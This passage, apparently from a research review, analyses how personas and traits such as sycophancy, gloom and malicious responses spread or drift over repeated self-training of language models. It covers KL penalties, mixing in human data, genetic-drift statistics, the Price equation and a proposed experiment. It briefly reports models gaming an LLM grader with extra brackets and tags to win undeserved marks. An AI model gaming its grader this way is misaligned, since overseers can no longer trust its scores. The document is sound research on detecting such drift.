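The formula does not depend on the model that training started from. If the reference and the reward stay the same, every round has the same optimum. If one round stops before reaching it, later rounds can move the model closer, but the objective does not push the model past it.

The result changes if the developer resets the reference to the latest model after every round. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward / β) again, so after T rounds

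new probability ∝ first reference probability × exp(reward / (β/T))

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is the optimum of a single round with the penalty weight divided by T. In the table, a persona writes 10 per cent of the first reference model's answers, its answers earn 0.2 more reward than the others, and β is 0.5.

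| Round | Persona's share, fixed reference | Persona's share, moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 2 | 14.2% | 19.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 45.1% |
| 10 | 14.2% | 85.8% |
| 20 | 14.2% | 99.7% |

*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) draws the same distinction between a fixed reference, which keeps the search near the first model, and an updated reference, which limits only the size of each step. The DPO loops in which Roe and colleagues found steady growth updated the reference every generation, setting it to that generation's starting checkpoint.

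A KL penalty with a fixed reference model protects that model's persona. The penalty helps preserve the seed persona if the developer uses the seed model as the reference, but works against it if the reference is the initial model from before seeding.

Developers still have reasons to move the reference or drop the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward model for training and a stronger one as a proxy for true quality. They compared a fixed reference at a β of 0.06 with resets every 200 steps at a β of 0.3, which by the formula should match after five resets. The training rewards were roughly equal, but the stronger model rated the summaries clearly higher with resets. In the main comparison, a 1-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summary 78 per cent of the time with resets and 62 per cent with a fixed reference. The researchers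 think that resets steer training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate, which the formula does not capture.

Whether the penalty helps also depends on the reward. On school mathematics problems with an answer key, the smallest model reached 52 per cent accuracy without a penalty and 44 per cent with one. Ackermann and colleagues note that recent projects, including the Olmo team's, have dropped the penalty when rewards come from an answer key. But when a language model did the grading, a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 38 per cent accuracy to 2 per cent without a penalty and rose to 56 per cent with one. Models trained without the penalty learned to get undeserved marks from the grader by adding extra brackets and tags. These tests measured the quality of the models' answers, not their personas.

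*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while performance on held-out tests falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, or stopping earlier. It also recommends keeping the original model as the reference, because updating the reference makes it easier for the trained model to drift from the original.

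### How far a small divergence lets a trait move

Pinsker's inequality turns a KL divergence into a limit on behaviour. For any property that a response either has or lacks,

change in the property's frequency ≤ √(KL / 2)

A divergence of 0.02 nats per response (nats are the unit used with natural logarithms) therefore allows the probability of any behaviour to change by at most 0.1. If 10 per cent of the reference model's responses flatter the user, at most 20 per cent of the new model's responses can. An exact calculation for this case lowers the limit to 16.5 per cent.

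With a fixed reference, that limit applies however many rounds the loop runs. With a moving reference, each round can move up to 0.02 nats from its own reference, and ten changes of up to 0.1 could in principle add up to 1. If every round used the full 0.02 nats to increase flattery, flattery's share would rise from 10 to 94 per cent in ten rounds. Sampling noise is unlikely to cause this, but a reward that consistently favours flattery could.

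The allowance also grows with the length of the text, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens, which allows a trait's frequency to change by up to 50 percentage points. At 2 nats or more, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits the change.

### Whether the penalty notices a change of character

The KL penalty depends on how improbable the new text is under the reference model, not on what the text expresses, so some changes of character add little to it. If flattering responses rise from 10 to 20 per cent and the model changes in no other way, the divergence is only 0.044 nats per response, however long the responses are. If a persona that appears in one in a million of the reference's responses came to appear in half of the model's, the divergence would be 6.2 nats per response. The penalty therefore strongly discourages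 an unfamiliar character but only weakly discourages the gradual spread of one that the reference already produces fairly often.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured the downsides of suppressing a trait this way. In one experiment, Qwen students picked up a tendency towards malicious responses while training on a teacher's outputs. The researchers tried KL penalties of increasing weight, and a separate penalty only on movement along a direction in the model that tracks the trait.

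| Restraint | Misaligned responses | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 26.3% | 99.2% |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| KL penalty, weight 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| KL penalty, weight 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Penalty on the trait's direction | 6.5% | 99.9% |

The KL penalty removed most of the trait only at a weight that also limited performance on the task. A weight that barely affected accuracy did little to reduce the trait. The targeted penalty avoided this trade-off, but developers can use it only for a trait that someone has already thought to look for.

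In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics with six methods, then tested it for Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic answers. These traits rose clearly under supervised fine-tuning and DPO once training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. With a weak KL penalty, weighted at 0.001, the traits showed no significant change at any stage.

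Other behaviour was less stable. Averaged across all amounts of training, 11.5 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the penalised model, compared with 8.5 per cent against the ordinarily fine-tuned one. Vennemeyer and colleagues stress that the penalised model's vulnerability grew slowly with further training, but its higher average is a reason not to treat a stable result on one persona test as proof that the whole character was unchanged.

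*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured a wider range of behaviour, covering 15 aspects that included sycophancy, truthfulness and power-seeking. Fine-tuning two models on mathematics and code changed their scores by an average of 4.7 percentage points, up or down. The strongest KL penalty halved this to 2.3 points. It also undid some improvements, as one would expect from a method that pulls a model back towards its reference, including the reference's faults.

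These three studies measure traits, so they are more relevant here than tests of summaries or arithmetic. But each used a fixed dataset instead of a self-training loop. They show that a KL penalty can limit character change within one generation. Whether it does so over many generations depends on the reference model, and none of the studies tested that.

### Staying close by training on one's own answers

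A model can also stay near its starting point without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared on-policy methods, which train a model on answers it has just written, with methods that use answers from elsewhere. The on-policy methods reached the same accuracy on science questions with a much smaller KL divergence from the initial model. One of them amounts to sampling answers and training on only the correct ones, which is the simplest verifier-filtered loop.

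If a verifier passes 60 per cent of a model's answers and the next model learns those perfectly, the new model's divergence from the old one is −log 0.6, or 0.51 nats per response. Filtering only removes answers and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so it cannot introduce a manner the model never had. Training on another writer's answers has no such limit, because the old model might have assigned them almost no probability.

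The evidence on behaviour supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. In Elcock and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning with a verifier moved the 15 aspects of behaviour by an average of 1.5 points, while supervised fine-tuning of the same four models moved them by 5.0. Their reinforcement learning also used a KL penalty, so the comparison can't show how much of the stability came from on-policy data.

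Most other measurements concern lost skills. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that models trained on-policy stayed closer to their starting points and forgot less, but the correlation between distance and forgetting was only 0.52, and some models that moved further forgot less. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness scores both fell as fine-tuned models moved away from their starting points, though they fell less in larger models. Distance from the initial model is therefore a useful warning sign but a poor substitute for measuring behaviour directly.

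On-policy training keeps each model close only to the one before it, so small changes can add up over many rounds, as they do with a moving reference.

### A simple model of mixing in human data

Human text can act as an anchor in the data instead of the training rule. Let η be the share of synthetic text in each training set, and let g be the factor by which the loop would multiply a trait in one round if left alone. Then

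next level = (1 − η) × human level + η × g × current level

If η × g is below 1, the trait settles at

final level = human level × (1 − η) / (1 − ηg)

With 90 per cent synthetic data and a gain of 1.05, the trait settles at about 1.8 times the human level. With a gain of 1.2, η × g is 1.08, so the trait keeps growing until it reaches its maximum. With the same gain but only 50 per cent synthetic data, the trait would settle at 1.25 times the human level, so human data can limit amplification without eliminating it.

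The gain should average 1 for unselected outputs sampled at a temperature of 1. When the gain is exactly 1, mixing in human text gradually brings the trait to the human level, even if a seed persona started the loop at four times that level.

A trait can take many rounds to level off. With 90 per cent synthetic data and a gain of 1.05, a trait that starts at the human level reaches only 1.35 times that level after ten rounds and is still rising. An experimenter who stopped there could not easily tell whether the growth had a limit.

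A trait that already appears in most answers has little room to grow, so a constant gain is unrealistic. The next table instead uses the selection rule from the preference loops, with choosers who multiply the odds of a flattering answer by 1.5 each round. Flattery appears in 10 per cent of the human text.

| Synthetic share of the training data | Final share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 24% | 11.5% |
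| 50% | 16.3% |
| 80% | 50.0% |
| 90% | 73.7% |
| 100% | 100% |

The first row uses Visokay and colleagues' estimate for crawlable web pages. In every row with human data, the loop reaches the same final share from any starting share. That share depends on the selector's preference and the human text, so the persona that wrote the first batch has no lasting influence.

### When enough reference data gives a single end point

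The calculation assumes that people's tastes stay the same. If tastes follow the model's output, a loop with no human data can lock in on different outputs depending on where it starts. Wei and colleagues proved that enough reference data, meaning data from a source that never changes, removes this dependence. Every loop then converges to the same combination of model and tastes if

η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

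Here τ is how sharply users distinguish between outputs. L_p = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)) bounds how strongly a change in the model carries over into the next round, and L_w = 2τe^(4τ) bounds how strongly a change in tastes carries over.

This condition is very demanding. Even if users are almost indifferent (τ close to zero), the sum in brackets is about 6, so at least five sixths of the data must come from the reference. At a τ of 5, the value in the experiments, the theorem requires that fewer than one example in ten billion be synthetic. Wei and colleagues say that these constants describe the worst case and that larger synthetic shares can work in practice.

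Their image experiments partly support this. When 90 per cent of the training pictures were real and spread evenly over ten classes, the model kept producing the classes in nearly equal proportions, whether users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats. But this was an easy test, because a model that learned such data perfectly would produce each class at least 9 per cent of the time whatever users picked.

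The content of the reference data matters as well as the amount. When half the pictures were real, four classes that users did not favour fell from about 10 per cent each to between 5.9 and 7.7 per cent after 20 rounds. Wei and colleagues then chose real pictures that included more of those four classes, which kept all four above 8 per cent with only a third of the data real.

Ferbach and colleagues derived a limit for fixed tastes that connects mixing with KL penalties. If users choose among K candidates and the training data contain λ synthetic examples for every real one, the model's divergence from the reference data never exceeds

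−log(1 − λ(K − 1))

as long as the loop starts from the reference distribution and λ is below 1/(K − 1). With four candidates and one synthetic example for every ten real ones, this gives 0.36 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, a trait's frequency could still change by up to 0.42. The guarantee disappears once a quarter of the data is synthetic, although a real loop might remain stable well beyond that.

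The proof also works if the reference data are saved outputs from the initial model. The loop is stable because the source stays fixed, and human authorship matters only because it determines which character the data preserve. Both teams' image experiments measured classes of pictures, so they test the mechanism but not its effect on a persona.

### When some of the choosers are hostile

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, considered a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. They proved that, with real data in every round, the model's eventual reward satisfies

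reward ≥ reward of the real data + φ × (1 + λ) × C

where φ is the share of malicious choosers and reward means the average of e^r, as ordinary users would judge it. C is the smallest covariance between the two groups' ratings over the course of the loop. If the groups broadly agree, C is positive and the model ends up better than the real data. If they want opposite things, C is negative and the guarantee of improvement is gone.

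Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. That seems right, although the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that the model will get worse. Real data also preserve a minimum share of each behaviour in the human text, even when the choosers are hostile. If 60 per cent of the human text is polite and half of each training set is human, at least 30 per cent of a perfectly trained model's output will be polite. But that is only half the rate in the human text, so it would do little to reassure a developer who wanted the model to stay as polite as that text.

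### Keeping old data or replacing it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) responded to model-collapse experiments that discarded all earlier data. They argued for accumulating data instead, so that each generation trains on the original human text and all the synthetic text since. Ferbach and colleagues later extended a proof that loops remain stable near the best fit to human data when they don't select among their outputs. The original proof covered synthetic shares of up to a third, and theirs allows larger shares if the best available model fits the human data closely enough.

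This work concerns quality and fidelity to the original data. For a trait with a constant gain, accumulating data has a different effect from keeping a fixed human share, because the human share shrinks with each generation. If every generation adds a batch as large as the original one, human text makes up half of the data after one round and an eleventh after ten. The table shows the trait's level in the training data relative to the human level.

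| Gain per round | Replacing, 10 rounds | Accumulating, 10 rounds | Accumulating, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.63 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 1.2 | 6.19 | 1.48 | 2.29 |

Accumulating data across rounds greatly slows amplification, because each new batch has to shift the average of everything before it. But the trait keeps rising toward its maximum, whereas with a fixed share of human data it can settle at a lower level. Wang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 suggest that preventing collapse may not be enough to stop such a trend.

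The web accumulates text in roughly this way, but the human-written text on it changes too. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that AI help alters the tone, vocabulary and meaning of what people write, and that a biased writing assistant can shift its users' opinions. New human text could then carry some of the models' manner back into training. Text written before chatbots became common avoids this problem, but it becomes more out of date every year.

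## How to tell amplification from drift

If a trait rises over several generations of self-training, the training may be steadily amplifying it, or it may have drifted upwards by chance. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how much the trait could change by chance alone. Population geneticists worked this out for genes that don't affect survival, which also become more or less common by chance as parents pass them on.

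### Copying without a preference

In the Wright-Fisher model, the standard model of genetic drift, each generation is a random sample of the one before. To apply it to self-training, suppose a share p of a model's texts show some trait, an experimenter samples n texts, and the next model reproduces the sample's share exactly. The sample's share equals p on average, so the expected share never changes. But any one sample's share usually differs slightly from p, and the next model reproduces that difference.

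These errors build up at a known rate. If the current share is x, each round of sampling shrinks the expected value of x(1 − x) by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After t generations, the variance of the share across separate runs is therefore

p(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − 1/n)^t)

The table applies this to a trait that starts in half of the texts.

| Texts per generation | Standard deviation after 1 generation | After 10 generations | Average generations until all or none of the texts show the trait |
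|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 42 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 139 |
| 250 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 347 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1,386 |

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same model to explain why language models lose variety, with words in place of gene variants. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) likewise concludes that forgetting takes a long time when the samples are large, at least for simple distributions. Drawing on older data also slows forgetting. In simulations from *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), each generation trained on a mixture of real data and output from all past models, and only one run in 100 ended up with a single output within 500 generations.

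Chance has a different effect when a trait starts out rare. Suppose a trait appears in 5 per cent of texts and each generation trains on 30 texts. After ten generations, about three quarters of runs have lost the trait, and its share in the others averages 20 per cent. In roughly one run in ten, its share has risen by at least 15 percentage points. The trait usually fades and occasionally spreads, but its average share across all runs stays at 5 per cent.

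In Roe and colleagues' imitation loops, trait scores similarly rose with small samples and stayed steady with large ones. Drift would explain this, but that is an inference, because they measured a trait score rather than a share of texts and did not fit a drift model to their results. Real loops may also drift faster than the formula implies, because a few extreme texts can influence the next model more than the rest, which makes a batch of 1,000 answers behave like a smaller one.

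### Checking the speed as well as the outcome

Linguists have used this model to test whether chance alone can explain a change. Blythe (2011) argues in *Neutral Evolution* that such a null model must be simple enough to yield the full range of outcomes, have few adjustable parameters, and leave out something that matters, so that rejecting it is informative.

His main example is New Zealand English. Settlers from Britain and Ireland brought competing pronunciations, and within about two generations one version of each had won. Under neutral copying, a version's chance of winning equals its starting share. Two of the winners had begun in the minority, but chance could still explain this, since the outcomes less likely than the real one had a combined probability of 74 per cent. However, the change happened far faster than the model allows. Neutral change takes time in proportion to the size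 of the community, and some 100,000 speakers had settled on a dialect in about 50 years.

The hopeless loops raise the same difficulty. In one setting, with 16 seed examples and 40 answers per generation, hopelessness rose in eight of ten repeats from the original seed model. Several hopeless loops reached scores of 83 or more. Under neutral copying with 40 texts, only about one run in ten gets that far from an even start by the tenth generation, so sampling noise alone seems too slow to explain these loops.

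One possible reason is that the next model does not show the trait at the same rate as its training data. Blythe notes that when a variant's chance of use is not proportional to its frequency, the process behaves as though selection were acting. A researcher could check for this without running the self-training loop by training fresh copies of the initial model on sets in which 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the texts show the trait. Under neutral copying, the models would show the trait at those same rates. If the 70 per cent set produced a model at 80 per cent and the 30 per cent set produced one at 20 per cent, there would be a tipping point between 30 and 70 per cent. A seed model just above it would usually become gloomier, and one just below it would usually recover. That would fit the sharp effect of adding or removing a couple of seed examples.

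### What the 15-point rule can detect

Roe and colleagues' 15-point rule uses a run's highest score from the fourth generation onwards, so each run gets several chances to pass by luck.

Suppose the difference from the seed score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 7 points, and a run has five independent chances to pass. A single check passes 1.6 per cent of the time, so the run passes with probability

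1 − (1 − 0.016)⁵ ≈ 0.08

The result depends heavily on the amount of noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Runs that pass by chance | Expected passes in 270 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.7% | 2 |
| 6 points | 3.1% | 8 |
| 7 points | 7.8% | 21 |
| 10 points | 29% | 79 |

The document loops produced 12 rises in 270 runs. Noise of a little over 6 points would account for all of them, but noise of 5 points would leave most unexplained. Roe and colleagues chose a threshold of 15 points to stay above the noise of their judging process, but text sampling and the randomness of training also add noise. Their own reading of the answers for one apparent rise in bliss was "roughly inconclusive".

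The calculation is only a rough guide. Each generation inherits errors from earlier ones, so five checks provide less information than five independent ones, but the inherited errors also make later scores more variable. Scores near zero have little room to vary. Counting falls of 15 points as well as rises would help, because noise alone should produce about as many of each, at least among loops that started far enough from both ends of the scale.

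Noise at this level does not explain the sycophancy setting that rose in five of ten repeats. If each repeat had an 8 per cent chance of showing a rise, five or more rises would occur in only about one in 1,700 sets of ten. Across the 17 settings that Roe and colleagues repeated, the chance of at least one such result is still only about 1 per cent. Five rises in 40 repeats across the four sycophancy settings is unremarkable, but all five came from the same setting. If the rises were distributed at random, that would happen only about once in 650 times.

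All ten repeats started from the same seed model, so they shared any accident in its training or measurement. If the researchers scored the seed model only once and that score was 7 points too low, every repeat would need a true gain of only 8 points to pass. With the same noise as before, about half would pass without any amplification. Alternatively, this seed model may have been close to a tipping point. Scoring the seed model many more times would test the measurement explanation, and the mixed training sets would test for a tipping point. Genuine growth from this seed model is also possible, but ten runs from one model cannot show that sycophantic models in general become more sycophantic.

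### What each explanation predicts

No single test separates all the explanations, but their predictions differ when a researcher changes the starting point, the data or the model. The "fixed judge" in the table is a selection step that always favours the same level of the trait.

| Test | Drift | Growth of the seed persona | Reversion to the prior | Fixed judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of many runs | Stays at the starting level | Moves further towards the persona | Moves towards the initial model's level | Moves towards the judge's favourite level |
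| Starts above and below a supposed attractor | Both averages stay put | Both rise, up to the limit of the scale | Both approach the initial model's level | Both approach the judge's favourite level |
| Opposite seed personas | Both averages stay put | They move apart | They move together | They approach the same level |
| Neutral seed | Runs spread around a flat average | No steady change | No steady change | Moves towards the judge's favourite level |
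| Continued instead of restarted weights | Runs still wander | Growth may accumulate | The pull weakens or disappears | Change accumulates faster |
| Different base model | Average still flat | Still follows the seed persona | The end point changes with the model | The end point stays the same |
| Larger samples | Runs spread apart more slowly | The average rise remains | The pull may weaken | The average shift remains |

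Averaging over runs works poorly when samples are small. With 30 texts per generation, the standard deviation of 27 points leaves an uncertainty of about 6 points in the average of 20 runs. With 1,000 texts, the uncertainty falls to about 1 point. A rise that disappears with larger samples was not necessarily drift, because larger samples also weaken the influence of a learner's prior. Starting some runs above the initial model's level and others below it separates the two explanations.

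Testing for an attractor requires a seed model that starts above the level where other loops settle. Suppose several gloomy loops start at a gloom score of 40 and level off near 80. If 80 is an attractor, a loop that starts at 95 should fall to about 80. If self-training only strengthens gloom, that loop should stay at 95 or rise further.

Yoon and colleagues ran a test close to the larger-samples test on the image generator Stable Diffusion, in a restarted loop. Picture quality still fell quickly with larger training sets, including sets with several pictures per prompt, so a shortage of samples was not the main cause. The most important factor was a sampling setting that controls how strictly pictures follow the prompt. Low values made successive generations blurrier, and high values exaggerated certain features and repeated patterns. They theorize that the setting acts as a hidden selection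 step that cuts off more of one tail of the distribution than the other, which moves the average steadily in one direction.

A low temperature could make the test with opposite personas misleading in the same way, by pushing a mostly gloomy loop and a mostly cheerful one apart. This would be amplification, but caused by the sampler. Repeating the loops at a temperature of 1 would show whether they still moved apart.

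A control loop trained only on human text shows what repeated training does without model output. In Proskurina and colleagues' human-only control, the gender gap varied with a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points over five rounds. In one of their restarted loops, it changed by 3 to 4 points between some generations. The control is a poor guide to how much the synthetic loops vary by chance, because it used the same biographies in every round and so had no sampling noise from new data. A closer comparison would draw a fresh sample of human biographies each round and run both kinds of loop more than once.

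More runs cannot correct for a biased judge. If a judge scores emojis as luckiness, it will do so in all 20 runs and the average will rise. A second judge from another model family gives some protection, especially if researchers hide from both judges which generation wrote each answer. Researchers should also report the trait score both with and without incoherent answers, because the most extreme answers may also be the least coherent, and removing them could hide a real change.

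### Separating selection from copying

When a loop filters its data, a rise could come from the filter or from what the next model learned. The Price equation, developed by George Price to describe natural selection, separates the two. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) gives it in terms of a selection bias and a transmission bias:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

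Here z is the trait score of one output and w is its weight in training, relative to the average weight. The covariance is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to get more weight. The other term is the weighted average of Δz, the change in score from each parent to its offspring. A text has no identifiable offspring in the next model, but we can calculate both terms by subtraction and they add up to the same total. Selection is the average score of the weighted training set minus the average of all the outputs, and copying is the next model's average minus that of the weighted training set.

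A researcher can also separate out sampling noise by estimating the current model's average from a large extra sample that plays no part in training. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps half:

| Measurement | Average gloom score | Change since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, large extra sample | 40 | – |
| The 1,000 answers | 41 | +1 from sampling |
| The 500 answers kept | 45 | +4 from selection |
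| The next model | 43 | −2 from copying |

Gloom rises by 3 points overall. The filter causes the rise, and the model's learning partly offsets it, since the next model is less gloomy than its training data. In a loop without selection, every w is 1, so the covariance is zero and any change must come from sampling or copying.

The extra sample should use a temperature of 1, even if the training answers do not, so that it can reveal bias from the sampler. The effect of a low temperature will then appear as a difference between the extra sample and the 1,000 training answers, and unlike sampling noise, it will recur across runs. The calculation works for loops that imitate or filter answers, but it does not apply directly to DPO, which also trains on rejected answers.

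The Price equation is true by definition. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) points out that it can show whether selection is occurring but not the mechanism behind it. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022), which applies the equation to the rules of online communities, labels everything outside the selection term "stochastic". In a self-training loop, that remainder, the copying term, could include a steady pull towards the initial model, steady growth of the seed persona, and noise. Only averaging the copying term over many runs can separate these effects.

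### A proposed experiment

A study could combine these tests using a single scale from cheerful (0) to gloomy (100), with an initial model that scores well away from both ends. The researchers would train ten seed models to score about 20 points gloomier than the initial model and ten to score about 20 points more cheerful, each with different training data and random seeds. Before running any loops, they would measure each seed model's starting score several times and accept or reject the model on that basis alone. Ten neutral seed models, trained on ordinary answers from the initial model, would serve as controls.

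Each seed model would be the starting point for three restarted loops and three continued loops, each lasting six generations. Every generation would train on 1,000 unselected answers, sampled at a temperature of 1. This comes to 1,080 trained models, not counting the seeds, which is realistic because Roe and colleagues evaluated more than 1,000 models for their study. Two judges would score answers to at least 100 held-out questions. The main result would use only the sixth generation, so that no run could pass because of a high score in an earlier one.

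Let G be the average change in gloom in the loops with gloomy seeds, and C the average change in gloom in the loops with cheerful seeds. The calculation needs two quantities:

A = (G − C) / 2

S = (G + C) / 2

A measures how far the two groups move apart, and S measures any movement they share. If gloomy loops gain 12 points of gloom and cheerful loops lose 4 points, A is 8 and S is 4. The seed personas grew by an average of 8 points, while something else shifted all the loops 4 points towards gloom. The neutral loops should also move about 4 points towards gloom. If the gloomy loops had instead lost 8 points of gloom and the cheerful ones had gained 8, A would be −8, which indicates reversion.

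The researchers should first average the results of the three loops from each seed model and treat that average as one observation, because those loops share their seed's peculiarities. If these averages have a standard deviation of 5 points, the 95 per cent confidence interval for A extends a little over 2 points either way. The researchers would set the following rule in advance and apply it separately to the restarted and continued loops.

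| 95 per cent interval for A | Decision |
|---|---|
| Entirely above 0 | The loop amplifies the seed persona |
| Entirely below 0 | The loop reverts towards the initial model |
| Includes 0 and stays within 5 points of it | Any average effect is small, and large changes in single runs are probably drift |
| Includes 0 and extends more than 5 points from it | Undecided: train more seed models and repeat |

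The researchers would conclude that amplification had occurred only if both judges found it and it remained after incoherent answers were removed. They would then repeat the experiment with a base model from another family and with 100 answers per generation. If A stayed positive with the new base model, the result could not be due only to the habits of one model. If A stayed about the same with 100 answers but the runs spread further apart, self-training would be producing both amplification and drift, and the experiment would have measured each.
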